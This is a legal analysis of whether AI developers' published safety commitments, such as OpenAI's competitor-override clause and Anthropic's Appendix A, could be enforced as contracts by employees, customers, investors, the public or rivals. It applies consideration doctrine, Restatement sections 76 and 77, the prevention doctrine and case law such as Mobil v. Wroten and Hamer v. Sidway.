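**Employees** have the best case, since the handbook decisions show how the work they have given can become consideration. Their strongest claims would rest on the promises addressed to them. Anthropic's policy commits the company to protect staff who report possible violations from retaliation, not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly, and to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, within limits for sensitive information. An Anthropic employee whom the company punished for reporting a violation would, much like Mettille, have a definite procedure to rely on and a personal loss.

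It is harder to show that the safeguards on the models are promises to employees. An employee could argue that Anthropic's commitment to delay a dangerous model helped persuade them to join or stay, and Amodei has said that responsible practices help the company recruit. In principle, people can bargain for something that mainly benefits others. But a court would have to find that a reasonable employee would read a rule about model releases as a term of the job, whereas the Pine River handbook dealt with Mettille's own discharge. Mettille's agreement was also oral. An AI researcher is more likely to have signed a written contract, possibly with a clause saying it is the whole agreement, which would make it harder to treat a published policy as an implied term.

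California law would probably apply to many of these employees, since both companies are based in San Francisco. California courts also have to consider when an employer may withdraw such a policy, as the California Supreme Court did in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell*. The handbook cases are only an analogy, so a lawyer preparing a claim in any state should also search for recent rulings on whether an AI developer's public safety statements can be a contract.

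**Customers** have paid or promised to pay, but it is difficult to link that payment to the framework. Section 71, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Grounds for Enforcing Promises*, requires that the promisor seek the payment in exchange for the promise and that the other party give it in exchange for that promise. A subscriber pays for access to a model, and the safety framework is a separate document that the developer published for everyone, including people who never buy anything.

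A customer doesn't have to make a separate payment for each promise, because a single performance can support any number of them, a rule the Minnesota Supreme Court cited from the Restatement. But the customer does have to show that the safety commitment was one of the promises in the deal. A contract clause requiring the developer to follow its framework would show this. Without one, the customer would have to rely on a public statement as an unwritten term, and many commercial contracts rule out unwritten terms. Anthropic assigns an official to check major contracts for consistency with its policy, but a contract can be consistent with the policy without promising the customer anything about it.

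A large business or government customer could therefore solve most of the problem by negotiating to have the commitment and its trigger copied into the contract. An ordinary user who clicks to accept standard terms cannot do this.

**Investors** who buy new shares pay the company for the shares and any promises in the purchase agreement. An early investor with enough bargaining power could insist on a safety term in the agreement. Someone who buys shares from an existing shareholder pays the company nothing. If a company describes its framework in a prospectus, the description may matter to whether it misled investors under securities law, but it does not make the framework a promise to each buyer.

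**Members of the public** are the people the safeguards mainly protect, but they have the weakest claim in contract. OpenAI does address them, writing that accountability is necessary so that "the public, governments, and our industry peers" can trust it to follow the framework. This gives a member of the public some basis for claiming to be a promisee, which section 2, as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Introduction*, defines as the person to whom the promisor addresses the promise. But there is no consideration, because OpenAI has asked the public for nothing in exchange for its safeguards, unlike the uncle in *Hamer v. Sidway*, who asked his nephew to give up drinking and smoking.

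Reading the framework and feeling reassured would not be enough. The California Supreme Court has stated that no act by the person receiving an offer can bind the other side unless that side agreed to be bound in return for it. Someone who changed their plans because of a safety commitment might have a reliance claim, which requires a promise but not a bargain.

Section 2 also uses a separate term, "beneficiary," for a person who would benefit from a promise made to someone else. American law lets some beneficiaries sue, but only to enforce a contract. If a government agency bought access to a model under a contract that required certain safeguards, the people those safeguards protected might argue that the contract was meant to benefit them. They could not make that argument from the published framework alone.

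**Rival developers** are the least obvious candidates. Anthropic writes in Appendix A that commitments like its own may help to avoid a race to the bottom if other developers also put safety first. This expresses a hope about what rivals will do and doesn't ask any of them to agree to anything. A rival that adopted strong safeguards could argue that it had accepted an offer to match Anthropic's, but under section 24 an offer must justify the other person in understanding that their agreement is invited and will conclude a bargain. If two developers signed an agreement to maintain matching safeguards, each would be the other's promisee, and each promise would be the consideration for the other. An override clause in that agreement would raise the section 77 question directly.

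## Applying Restatement sections 76 and 77 to an override clause

Sections 76 and 77 matter most when a developer gives only a promise in return for someone else's promise, as in a pact between two developers. In a simpler deal, a biosecurity foundation promises a developer a $1 million grant next year, and the developer promises in return to keep a filter that stops its model from helping people make dangerous pathogens. If the developer may remove the filter whenever it likes, the foundation has received nothing for its promise and doesn't have to pay, just as Orange Crush didn't have to keep supplying its bottler. If the override clause leaves the developer with a real duty, both promises count as consideration.

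By contrast, the developer also promises most customers access to the model, and that promise is enough to support their promise to pay. An illusory safeguard clause won't invalidate such a contract, but it gives the customer no right to the safeguard. In both cases, a lawyer would check whether the developer could keep its safeguard promise by doing nothing.

### The rules in the first Restatement

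The first Restatement has blunter rules and some very useful examples. Williams (1931), *Restatement of the Law of Contracts of the American Law Institute*, prints the first Restatement's sections on consideration with notes on Missouri cases, and Murray (1933), *Restatement of the Law of Contracts Annotated with Kentucky Decisions*, does the same for Kentucky. The second Restatement is numbered differently, so section 77 of the first is not the rule on illusory promises.

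Under that older section 77, any promise is generally good consideration, "whether absolute or conditional." According to the drafters' comment, a conditional promise isn't disqualified just because the condition may never happen, which would let the promisor do nothing without breaking the promise. Section 79 covers a promisor who reserves a choice between courses of conduct. Each course must be something that would be consideration if the other side had bargained for it alone. If any course fails this test, the promise is not consideration, because the promisor can always pick that course.

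The drafters illustrated section 79 with short examples about two people, A and B:

- A promises to act as B's agent for three years, and B agrees but may cancel at any time. B has promised nothing. If B has to give thirty days' notice, B's promise counts.
- A offers B up to 5,000 bushels of wheat at $2 each, and B agrees to buy as many as B chooses to order. B has promised nothing. If B must order at least 1,000 bushels, there is a contract.
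- A promises to sell B certain goods "unless A should decide not to sell the goods to anyone." This counts, because A can avoid selling to B only by giving up every other buyer too.
- A promises either to give B a book or to pay B an undisputed debt that A already owes. This doesn't count, because A can choose to pay the debt, which A had to do anyway.

The quickest way to apply the rule is to find the least the promisor can do and still keep the promise. If B must give thirty days' notice to end the agency, B has to keep the agent for at least thirty days. That obligation is why the notice period matters, and the bottler in *Miami Coca-Cola* had no notice period.

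Courts have sometimes been generous in finding such a minimum. In *Sylvan Crest Sand & Gravel Co. v. United States*, as summarized by Lexplug, the federal government had kept the power to cancel a purchase "at any time." The appeals court decided that this power was limited, and that the government had promised either to take the goods or to give notice of cancellation within a reasonable time. Murray noticed that Kentucky judges were similarly generous, reading a promise to deliver what the seller "could or would" as simply "could," and reading into a mineral lease a promise to begin work within a reasonable time. He thought other decisions would have been better if the judges had read the contracts this way. Someone relying on a loosely worded safety commitment could ask for the same treatment, although it's harder to get if the developer has written plainly that it may drop the safeguard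 for any reason and without delay.

### What the second Restatement added

The second Restatement keeps the general idea that a promise is consideration if the promised performance would be. It deals with conditions in section 76 and with choices in section 77:

- **Section 76(1):** A conditional promise is not consideration if the promisor knows, when making it, that the condition cannot occur.
- **Section 76(2):** If the condition is a performance by the promisor, the promise is one of alternative performances, which section 77 governs, unless the promisor also promises to make the condition occur.
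- **Section 77(a):** A promise that reserves a choice of alternative performances is consideration if each alternative would have been consideration on its own.
- **Section 77(b):** Such a promise is also consideration if one alternative would have been, and there is, or appears to the parties to be, a "substantial possibility" that events will eliminate the worthless alternatives before the promisor chooses.

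Outside these two exceptions, a promise that reserves a choice is not consideration under section 77.

The main addition in the second Restatement is section 77(b). Under the old section 79, one worthless option kept a promise from being consideration, even if later events might eliminate that option. Section 76(2) states explicitly what the example about selling to nobody had only implied. Section 76(1) applies only if the promisor knows that the condition is impossible. The nearest rule in the first Restatement, section 78, also covered a promisor who had "reason to know" that a worthless act would satisfy the promise.

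Section 77(b) requires a "substantial possibility," which is less than a probability. NYU Law's *Contracts Outline* (2008), a student summary, paraphrases this as circumstances "likely" to eliminate the worthless option, which makes the exception sound harder to meet than it is.

### When an outside event ends the duty

Section 76 covers conditional promises. In the Restatement's vocabulary, a condition has to occur before a duty falls due, whereas a trigger ends a duty, but a promise with a trigger can easily be rewritten as a conditional promise. "We will keep the filter unless a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without one" means the same as "on any day when no rival has yet released a comparably dangerous model without a filter, we will run ours," where the condition is that no such release has happened so far.

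With the clause in that form, the developer's promise is consideration under section 76(1), however uncertain the future is, unless the developer knows on signing that the condition cannot occur. Williston explains in *Final Definition Of Valid Consideration In Bilateral Contracts* that someone who makes a conditional promise may never have to act on it but has accepted a chance of having to, and that this chance is enough for consideration.

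The New York opinion in *Hamer v. Sidway* cites an English case, *Shadwell v. Shadwell*, about a promise that ended on an outside event. The opinion, which Verkerke reprints, includes the letter in which an uncle, pleased by his nephew's engagement, promised him £150 a year until he earned 600 guineas a year as a barrister. The English court enforced the promise even though it had an end condition, and the uncle couldn't decide when that condition would be met. He had also written that the nephew's own admission would be the only evidence he required of the income, so he couldn't end the payments by announcing that his nephew was doing well. AI developers, by contrast, usually decide for themselves whether the event that triggers an override has happened.

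Williams cites a 1910 Missouri case that is closer to an AI override because the promise depended on what competitors did. A printing firm had a contract to print one catalogue, and later ones if its price was no higher than that of other responsible firms. The court treated the contract as binding. The customer couldn't set rival printers' prices, just as an AI developer can't decide what its rivals release. But the contract also included a firm order for the first catalogue, which may have been enough consideration by itself.

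The case is harder when the trigger has already happened. Suppose a rival released a dangerous model without a filter in March, and the developer signs with the foundation in April. The developer's promise is conditional on no rival having done this, so the condition can no longer be met. If the developer knew about the release, its promise is not consideration under 76(1). If it didn't know, perhaps because the rival had trained its model in secret, the promise is still consideration. Williston considered the same problem in *A Promise Contingent On An Unknown Past Event Is Valid Consideration*. He acknowledged that if the parties had known the truth, they would have seen that the promisor "really bound himself for nothing."

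For this purpose, the relevant date is when the contract was made, not when the developer published its framework. A commitment that was meaningful when the developer announced it could therefore be illusory for a customer who signs after the triggering event.

An outside event also can't create a bargain. In *Consideration Distinguished From Condition*, another section of Williston's treatise, a man promises $5,000 if someone else's house burns down within a year. He gets nothing in exchange, so he has promised a conditional gift and owes nothing even if the house burns.

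### When the promisor's own act ends the duty

Some older writers rejected promises whose conditions the promisor controlled. *Condition In Power Of One Party*, a treatise section, describes performance under such a promise as "purely optional" and concludes that there is no contract unless the document is under seal, a formality that took the place of consideration. Lawyers in civil-law countries, whose law descends from Rome's, call a condition of this kind potestative.

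Section 76(2) is less strict because it turns the promise into a choice. The promisor can either bring about the condition and perform, or not bring it about. A court then tests both options under section 77(a).

This helps with H2O's example of a seller who offers his car "if I mow the lawn tomorrow." He can mow and sell, or he can leave the grass alone. Leaving it alone would mean giving up a legal right, as the nephew in *Hamer* did with tobacco, so it would be consideration if the buyer had bargained for it. Read literally, section 77(a) therefore makes the seller's promise good consideration. The casebook's "probably" illusory is still a fair guess at how a judge would react, since nobody really pays for uncut grass, but the literal test doesn't depend on how much the seller gives up under each option.

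Murray found Kentucky courts applying much the same logic to employers, usually without discussing it. They upheld promises to employ someone as long as the company used the patents he had assigned to it, as long as the company existed, or as long as it stayed in business on the Ohio River. Each employer could end the job, but only by giving up something else. Page, in *Contract Terminable At Option Of One Party*, similarly describes the kind of exit that defeats a promise as one a party can use at its "own uncontrolled discretion" without giving up any legal right.

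A Kentucky court did not hold a seller to an agreement that let the buyer refuse any goods it found it couldn't use for an unforeseen reason. The buyer only had to find that it couldn't use the goods, even though the clause seemed to depend on an outside event. The doctor in a similar agreement that Williston cites could return to practice only if "unforeseen circumstances" forced him to. An override "if competitive conditions require it" would have the same weakness as the buyer's clause, because the developer could nearly always find that they required it.

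### Why a competitor trigger does not fall under section 77(b)

Section 77(b) describes the opposite of an override clause that depends on a rival, although a lawyer defending such a clause might cite it first because it is about events.

Suppose the developer tells the foundation, "We may drop the filter for any reason until two rivals sign an industry agreement, and after that we will keep it." The developer could drop the filter the day after making this promise. But there may be a substantial possibility that the rivals will sign before the developer decides whether to drop it, and from then on it would have to keep the filter. The foundation has bargained for that possibility, which is enough for consideration under 77(b).

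With a competitor trigger, the developer cannot drop the filter until a rival's release gives it that option. Section 77(b) covers events that may eliminate a worthless option, but here the event creates one, the option of dropping the filter, and no later event has to remove it. The clause belongs under section 76, as an ordinary conditional promise, and a lawyer who tried to fit it into 77(b) might wrongly conclude that the promise is illusory.

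The other side could object that the clause fails section 77 because, after the trigger, it lets the developer choose between keeping the filter and dropping it, and dropping it is worth nothing to the foundation. But the developer can't drop the filter until someone else has acted, so it can't use that option to avoid its promise on the day it signs. The agency example also supports the developer, because a later period without any duty doesn't cancel an earlier duty. B owes the agent nothing after the thirty days' notice runs out, but B still gave consideration because of what B owed during those thirty days.

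The objection does show that the period after the trigger needs its own analysis. If the developer must then choose between full safeguards and some lesser duty, section 77(a) is the right test for that choice.

### Four versions of one clause

The foundation and the developer could write the override in several ways, and small changes in wording have large effects.

| Type of override | Wording | Is the developer's promise consideration? | Governing rule |
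|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned | "We will keep the filter, but we may remove it at any time." | No | 77 |
| Developer's own act | "We will keep the filter unless we release a new flagship model." | Probably, but the promise is thin | 76(2), then 77(a) |
| Rival's release, nothing owed afterwards | "We will keep the filter unless a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without a comparable filter." | Yes, unless the developer knew this had already happened | 76(1) |
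| Rival's release, with a remaining duty | The same, plus: "We may then weaken our filter but will keep it stronger than the rival's." | Yes | 76(1) before the trigger, 77(a) after it |

Under the unconditioned override, the developer could sign and then remove the filter the next day without breaking a promise. The foundation could therefore refuse to pay the grant. If the foundation had accepted several months of filtering before it backed out, it might owe something for those months, because Murray found that courts allowed recovery for the part of an illusory agreement that the parties had already carried out.

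The clause about a new flagship model gives the developer a choice between running the filter and releasing the model. Nobody can require the developer to release a model, so a release would be consideration if someone had bargained for it, and the promise satisfies 77(a) even though the foundation doesn't want the release. The first Restatement's drafters used the same test to accept promises in which the promisee wants only one of the options and the promisor keeps the other for its own advantage. But a developer that releases new models regularly has promised very little. A clause such as "unless we publish a revised policy" would be worse, because publishing the revision only announces the decision and is no more of a burden than the bottler's letter. "Unless we stop offering the model to anyone" would be better. It matches the example about selling to nobody, and the foundation would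 lose little, since a model that nobody can use hardly needs a filter.

In the version where a rival's release ends the developer's duty entirely, the developer breaks its promise if it removes the filter before the release but can remove it for good afterwards. The foundation could still owe the whole grant, which it might not expect. It bargained for a conditional promise and received one, much as a homeowner owes the insurance premium even if the house never burns. According to the Restatement's comments on conditions, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach*, one condition can qualify the duties of both parties. The foundation should therefore draft the agreement so that the rival's release ends its payments as well as the developer's duty.

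Adding the sentence about staying ahead of the rival does not change the developer's duty before the trigger. After the trigger, the developer can keep its original filter or switch to a weaker one that is still stronger than the rival's. Either would be consideration on its own, so the developer can never keep its promise by doing nothing.

### What a remaining duty changes

A remaining duty is whatever the developer must still do after the trigger has occurred and the developer has used the override. The third version in the table has no remaining duty and is still a valid promise, so a court can find consideration without one when the trigger is truly external. A remaining duty mostly protects the promise when something goes wrong with the trigger.

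A remaining duty gives the foundation something to enforce after the rival's release. It also helps if the release had already happened when the parties signed and the developer knew it. The developer's promise would otherwise fail as consideration under section 76(1), but with a remaining duty the developer has still promised to stay ahead of the rival, and that is consideration from the first day.

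The remaining duty also helps if a court decides that the developer could bring about the trigger itself, or that the trigger was so vague that the developer could invoke it whenever it liked. The developer would then have a free choice between full safeguards and the lesser duty, but the lesser duty would still count as consideration under 77(a). A commitment can be binding on that basis even if its override has no conditions. "We may weaken the filter at any time, but it will always block requests about smallpox" is a real promise about smallpox. So a developer can make a commitment binding with an outside trigger, a remaining duty, or both. A customer who can get only one is choosing between full protection until an event that may never come and a lower level of protection in all circumstances.

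The remaining duty doesn't have to be large, because courts don't ask whether consideration is worth as much as what the other side gave for it. The first Restatement had a separate section on this. But some duties are too empty to count at all:

- If a statute already requires the lesser safeguards, promising them may add nothing. The example of the book and the debt shows why, since A could satisfy the promise by doing only what A already had to do. The first Restatement applied the same rule to duties owed to the public, so long as nobody could honestly and reasonably dispute them. A developer that promises to do somewhat more than the statute requires avoids the problem.
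- If the developer only has to announce the change, it can still drop the safeguard immediately. An announcement thirty days in advance would count, because the developer would have to keep the safeguard for those thirty days.
- If the developer promises "whatever safeguards we then consider desirable," it has kept the free choice that the rule is meant to exclude. A promise to keep the safeguards it honestly judges necessary would be stronger, because good faith would limit the judgment.

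### OpenAI's section 4.3 under these rules

Suppose the foundation's contract incorporated the *Preparedness Framework* and the foundation gave its promise in exchange for OpenAI's commitments. OpenAI's basic commitment is not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. That commitment already depends on OpenAI's own conduct, since it applies only if OpenAI wants to deploy such a model. Under 76(2), OpenAI has a choice between holding the model back and deploying it with sufficient safeguards. A person could bargain for either, so the commitment passes 77(a). It closely resembles A's promise to sell to B or to nobody.

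The competitor clause then loosens that duty if a rival develops or releases a comparably capable system without comparable safeguards. This is an outside event under 76(1), and OpenAI's promise would fail only if OpenAI knew, when it signed the contract, that the event had already freed it. That is hard to show, because OpenAI must rigorously confirm the rival's conduct, assess the effect on overall risk and publicly acknowledge the adjustment before the clause frees it.

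In the Restatement's terms, these requirements are cumulative, because all of them must be met before OpenAI may use the override. OpenAI controls its own confirmation, but requiring it can only further limit when OpenAI may use the override, since the rival still has to act first. The result would be different if OpenAI could adjust its safeguards after either a rival's release or its own finding that the risk landscape had changed. It could then make the finding without waiting for a release, and the rest of the clause would have to supply the consideration.

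After the trigger, OpenAI "could adjust" its safeguards, so it can choose between its original level and a lower one. If it chooses the lower level, it must still be more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. OpenAI doesn't otherwise owe the foundation either option, and each would be consideration if the foundation had bargained for it. Section 4.3 therefore matches the fourth version in the table, with some extra limits. OpenAI's promise would probably still be consideration even if a court thought the trigger was too easy to meet.

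If a rival had no safeguards at all, OpenAI's duty to stay more protective would be much less valuable but not illusory, because the law requires only some duty and OpenAI doesn't control the rival's safeguards. The public acknowledgment adds little on this point, since OpenAI doesn't have to make it in advance. A customer negotiating with OpenAI could improve its position by asking for a notice period and a named safeguard that stays in place whatever the rival does.

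OpenAI's commitment to halt development of a Critical model may be even firmer. If section 4.3 lets OpenAI adjust only the level of its safeguards and not the halt, no competitor's conduct could release it from that commitment. OpenAI uses the "baseline risk" factor in section 4.2 to decide whether its safeguards are sufficient, so that factor is not an override. The legal question there is how much freedom OpenAI has in that decision.

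### Anthropic's Appendix A under these rules

In Appendix A, the outside event usually starts a duty. Such a promise is easier to classify because it has the same form as H2O's promise to sell a car if it rains. Anthropic owes nothing under the appendix until a scenario occurs, but it has still given consideration if the scenario might occur and Anthropic has accepted a duty to act in that case.

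Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors when all of them have strong safety measures is the purest example of a duty that depends on outside events. One competitor without such measures is enough to keep the duty from arising, so a critic could argue that the condition is so improbable that Anthropic has promised nothing. Under section 76(1), the critic would have to show that Anthropic knew the condition could not occur, not just that it was improbable. Anthropic could answer that its competitors might all improve, perhaps because a government required it.

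The lead scenario depends on both Anthropic's own conduct and an outside event. Anthropic must have developed a highly capable model or be about to, and no competitor can be about to do the same. Anthropic could avoid the duty by not building such a model. Under 76(2) this is a choice of alternatives, and not building the model is a serious forbearance, so the promise satisfies 77(a). Now that Anthropic has told investors it has met the threshold behind the phrase "highly capable," forbearance looks like the less likely choice, and the duty will probably depend on how close the competitors are.

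For general upleveling, Anthropic promises only a "significant effort" to adopt a competitor's better safeguard. An effort is a performance that someone could bargain for, so the promise counts as consideration even though it guarantees no result.

These commitments could all be consideration, but they would give a foundation that paid for them much less certain protection than OpenAI's clause would. OpenAI owes its duty from the start and may later reduce it, while Anthropic may never owe the duty at all.

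Appendix A also leaves Anthropic no remaining duty, so once Anthropic lost its lead, the foundation would have to rely on the company's plans, many of which are forecasts. For a firm minimum, the foundation would need a separate sentence in its contract, such as "whether or not any scenario in Appendix A applies, Anthropic will keep the filter on every model it offers to the public." Anthropic could keep that promise only by running the filter or by offering no models, and either would be consideration under section 77(a).

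## Checking that the triggering event is outside the developer's control

Under section 76, a promise with an outside trigger counts as consideration because the developer can't free itself from the promise. That reasoning fails if the developer can bring about the trigger whenever it likes. Most real events fall between the rain and the lawn in H2O's examples, so courts have had to decide how much influence a promisor may have over the event that releases it.

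### A lease, a sale and a ship

The lease in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Mobil Oil Corporation v. Wroten* (1973) closely resembles an override clause, because one party could end it only after certain events. Jennings and Beatrice Wroten agreed to lease Mobil their land, which had a hardware store on it, for a service station, and Mobil accepted in May 1970. Mobil could terminate the lease if it did not get acceptable permits within a reasonable time, or if anyone appealed permits it had received. Mobil spent about $5,000 pursuing the permits, which involved litigation with the Town of Newport. In February 1972 it told the Wrotens that it had all the permits and asked for the land within nine months. The Wrotens refused, arguing that Mobil had promised nothing because it could cancel at will.

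Vice Chancellor Short ordered the Wrotens to honor the lease. Mobil could end the lease only if one of the two events happened, and he read into it a duty to make a good-faith effort to get the permits. The permits had to be "acceptable" to Mobil, but he required the company to judge that reasonably. The Wrotens had relied on a 1933 federal decision involving DuPont, but DuPont's right to terminate was unconditional.

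Mobil had a good deal of influence over both events, but the court did not treat this as a defect. Mobil filed the applications and chose the station's layout, signs and capacity, and a larger station would presumably have attracted more appeals.

The wording of an exit clause can matter as much as the event that triggers it. In the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *DiBenedetto v. DiRocco* (1953), a buyer agreed to pay $8,500 for a property in Philadelphia and put down $100. He could cancel and get his deposit back if he "cannot make the settlement" (complete the purchase). He gave notice that he would buy and came on the settlement day ready to pay, but the sellers did not appear. A lower court dismissed his suit because it thought the agreement had never bound him.

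Chief Justice Horace Stern disagreed, writing that "cannot" refers to inability, not unwillingness. If the sellers had sued, the buyer would have had to prove that he was unable to complete the purchase, so he would have lost if he had the money and changed his mind. An AI developer that may drop a safeguard only if it "cannot" maintain it has therefore promised much more than one that may drop a safeguard it "no longer considers appropriate." A rival's release would not by itself satisfy the stricter wording, since it doesn't prevent the developer from running a filter.

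In the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Scott v. Moragues Lumber Co.* (1918), the triggering event was the promisor's own choice. Scott offered to charter a ship to a lumber company if he bought the ship. He bought it and then, according to the company, chartered it to someone else. He argued that the contract bound nobody because it depended on his own will. The court replied that a contract can be valid "even though the event may depend upon the will of the party" who later tries to escape it. Scott did not have to buy the ship, but once he did, his promise was as binding as if it had been unconditional.

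These cases are weaker support for a claim against an AI developer than they first appear. Mobil and the Philadelphia buyer had the right to withdraw but were suing to enforce their contracts, as the bottler was in *Miami Coca-Cola*. Scott, as an AI developer would be, was a defendant trying to escape his promise, but he had already bought the ship. The other two courts also had a second reason for their decisions, because Mobil had obtained its permits and the buyer had given his notice. None of the three courts had to bind a promisor who wanted to withdraw while the event was still undecided.

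### Where courts draw the line

A promise is most clearly illusory when the person making it is free to choose whether to perform. In *Utility Appliance Corp. v. Kuhns*, the same Pennsylvania court considered an oral agreement with a distributor of air cooling units. She had not agreed to buy any units, to stop selling competitors' products, or to spend any time or money on promotion. Her own witness testified that these matters were entirely up to her, and the court called her obligations illusory.

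Some courts have enforced a contract even though one party was free to withdraw. *Contracts*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, describes *United States v. Weisbrod* (1953), in which a buyer bid for government surplus sodium carbonate. The government could withdraw the goods at any time before he removed them and would owe him only a refund. A federal appeals court still held him to his bid. A claimant could cite the decision to defend a loosely worded safety commitment, but it is hard to reconcile with *Miami Coca-Cola* and would be weak support on its own.

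A promisor has no influence over events such as the accidental destruction of goods, which the Restatement's comments, reproduced in *Breach*, describe as within no one's control. The same comments describe an architect's approval of building work as within a third party's control.

Many conditions depend on both the promisor's effort and someone else's decision. The Restatement's example is a buyer who must go through with a house purchase only if a named bank approves his mortgage. He hasn't promised that the bank will approve, but a court will require him to make reasonable efforts to get the approval. Otherwise he could cancel the purchase by never applying. The Delaware court likewise required Mobil to make reasonable efforts to get its permits.

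A promisor can have considerable influence over an event without making its promise illusory. Courts reject the promise if the promisor can leave just by deciding to. If leaving requires another person's decision, or an inability that the promisor would have to prove, courts tend to uphold the promise and control any abuse by requiring good faith. *Scott* extends this to some of the promisor's own acts, as long as the act is more than an announcement that the promisor wants to leave.

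### Where a competitor's release falls

A rival's release is most like an appeal against Mobil's permits, because an outsider decides, for its own reasons, whether it happens. A developer that wants to drop a safeguard on a particular day can't make the release happen then, but it can make a release more likely in several ways, which don't all have the same legal effect.

A developer that races puts pressure on rivals to release sooner, perhaps with less time to build safeguards. Amodei concedes that leading speeds up the whole field. But each rival still chooses whether to release and what protections to include, so the triggering event remains outside the developer's control.

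A developer that publishes its methods may help a rival build a model with the same dangerous capability. The developer usually can't predict who will use the methods or when, so publishing gives it even less control over the triggering event than racing does.

The event is harder to classify when the developer releases its own model before a rival does. If the developer offers the model only through its own service, the rival's later release is still the rival's decision. But if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, another company can remove the safeguards and release the altered version. The developer would then have supplied nearly everything needed for the triggering event, and a court might hesitate to call that event outside the developer's control.

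Licensing can give the developer actual control over the triggering event, because the license can require the other company to keep the filter. If the developer omits that requirement and the other company releases the model unfiltered, the release is largely the developer's own doing. The same is true of a release by a subsidiary. OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI developer" and does not exclude licensees or companies in which OpenAI has a stake.

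Even if the developer could set off the trigger by licensing its model, its promise might still be technically valid, since section 76(2) would apply as it does to the clause about releasing a new flagship model. But the biosecurity foundation that paid for the filter would have received very little for its money.

Anthropic's lead scenario raises a milder version of the problem. A long enough delay could end the duty to delay, but Anthropic would first have to delay as it promised.

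### When the developer helped to cause the event

Contract law has a separate rule, often called the prevention doctrine, for promisors who bring about their own excuse. Under section 245 of the Restatement, if a party's breach "contributes materially" to the failure of a condition on its own duty, the law excuses the condition and the party still has to perform.

The condition in an override clause is that no rival has yet released a comparable model without a filter. If the developer's own breach materially contributed to such a release, the developer can't use the release as an excuse.

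Suppose two developers sign a pact to keep matching filters, and each may weaken its filter if the other does. The first breaks the pact by secretly removing its filter. The second finds out and weakens its own, as the pact allows. The first can't then defend itself by pointing to the second developer's weaker filter, because its own breach led the second to weaken it.

Outside a case like that, the rule is narrow because it requires a breach, and racing, publishing and licensing aren't breaches unless the developer has promised not to do them. The duty of good faith, which American law reads into every contract, fills part of the gap. A developer would very likely violate that duty if it gave a rival an unfiltered model in order to free itself from its own filter, but it would not if it published a paper for ordinary scientific reasons.

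Careless security is a more realistic example. Suppose the contract also requires the developer to protect its model from theft, the developer neglects this, and a rival releases a system built from the stolen model. The neglect is a breach even though the developer did not intend the result. The California Court of Appeal's *Jacobs v. Tenneco West, Inc.* (1986) helps a claimant in this position. The contract depended on approval by Tenneco's board, and Tenneco argued that it need not prove what the board would have decided unless the plaintiffs first showed that its officers had knowingly acted in bad faith. The court rejected this argument, relying on section 245.

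Causation is a further difficulty. New Jersey Courts' *Charge 4.10F*, a model jury instruction, does not excuse a condition that would have failed whatever the defendant did. A developer could often argue that its rival would have released the model anyway. If other courts follow *Jacobs*, the developer would have to prove this, but it might well succeed when several companies are building similar models.

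The parties can also contract around the prevention doctrine. In the New York case *Thor Props., LLC v Chetrit Group LLC*, the plaintiff invoked the doctrine in a dispute over payments under a settlement. The court explained that the doctrine applies only when it is consistent with the parties' intent, and pointed to their clear terms on refunds. A developer that wrote "whatever the cause of the release" into its override would have a strong argument that the doctrine didn't apply.

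A court would also be unlikely to require the developer to try to prevent the rival's release. Mobil and the house buyer had to try because each had an application to file. A developer has no similar step to take with a rival, so a customer who wanted the developer to act, such as by asking the rival to restore its filter first, would have to put that in the contract.

### Whether the event has already happened

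If the outside event occurred before the contract began, the developer could be free to use its override from the first day. A contract can validly depend on a past event, and the Restatement gives the example of a marine insurance policy covering a loss that may already have happened.

Whether an old release counts depends partly on verb tense. "Unless a rival releases" can refer to future releases only, whereas "unless a rival has released" includes past ones. When a contract has two reasonable meanings, courts generally prefer the one that works against the party that wrote it, usually the developer. When in doubt, they also prefer a reading that makes it less likely that someone who has already performed will get nothing in return. A customer who has paid in advance could use both arguments to exclude earlier releases.

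The developer's knowledge matters when a court asks whether its promise was consideration, but it matters less afterwards, because under the Restatement a duty can end without either party knowing. In its example, a shipper has to pay only if a ship sails directly to its destination. If the ship stops on the way, the shipper can refuse to pay without breaking the contract, even if he hasn't heard about the stop. Likewise, a developer might remove its filter to save money, be sued, and learn during the lawsuit that a rival had released an unfiltered model months earlier. Under a bare trigger, that release could be a complete defense. OpenAI's clause is better on this point, because a release would not free OpenAI unless OpenAI had confirmed it.

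A lawyer has to repeat the check whenever the parties renew the contract, and possibly when the developer republishes its promise. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. OpenAI wrote in its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers compliance with California and EU rules, that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The statement is probably too general to count as a new promise, but OpenAI would find it awkward to argue after making it that events had already made the old promise meaningless.

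Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation motivating its rewrite, in which one developer pauses while careless rivals carry on, "has not yet arisen." It kept that statement in the July version. In *DiBenedetto*, the buyer's notice that he would complete the purchase counted as an admission that he was able to. Anthropic's statement could similarly count against it if it later claimed that rivals' conduct had already freed it from its commitment by July.

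However, Anthropic's statement covers only a situation in which a developer has paused and its rivals haven't, so it could be true even if a rival had released a dangerous model with poor safeguards by July. The delay that Amodei announced on November 30 brings that situation closer, although postponing one model is well short of a general pause. Someone signing a contract in December should therefore ask for a new statement.

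Anthropic's rewrite also shows that a promisor might not wait for the triggering event before dropping a commitment. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, the policy had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. Yet Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its old commitment while it still thought that situation lay in the future.

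In the April 2025 document that contains section 4.3, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, though it was "on the cusp" of more powerful systems. If no rival was far ahead of OpenAI, no rival's model could have reached the High threshold, and the trigger probably hadn't occurred. That inference is much weaker for a contract signed after September 2026, when OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, because by then rivals had had well over a year to reach High.

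Open-weight models are the most likely to have triggered the clause. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run the model. Users can retrain such a model to answer requests it was built to refuse, and the developer can't monitor them or take the model back. It would therefore be hard to protect an open-weight model with High capability as well as a model that OpenAI runs on its own servers.

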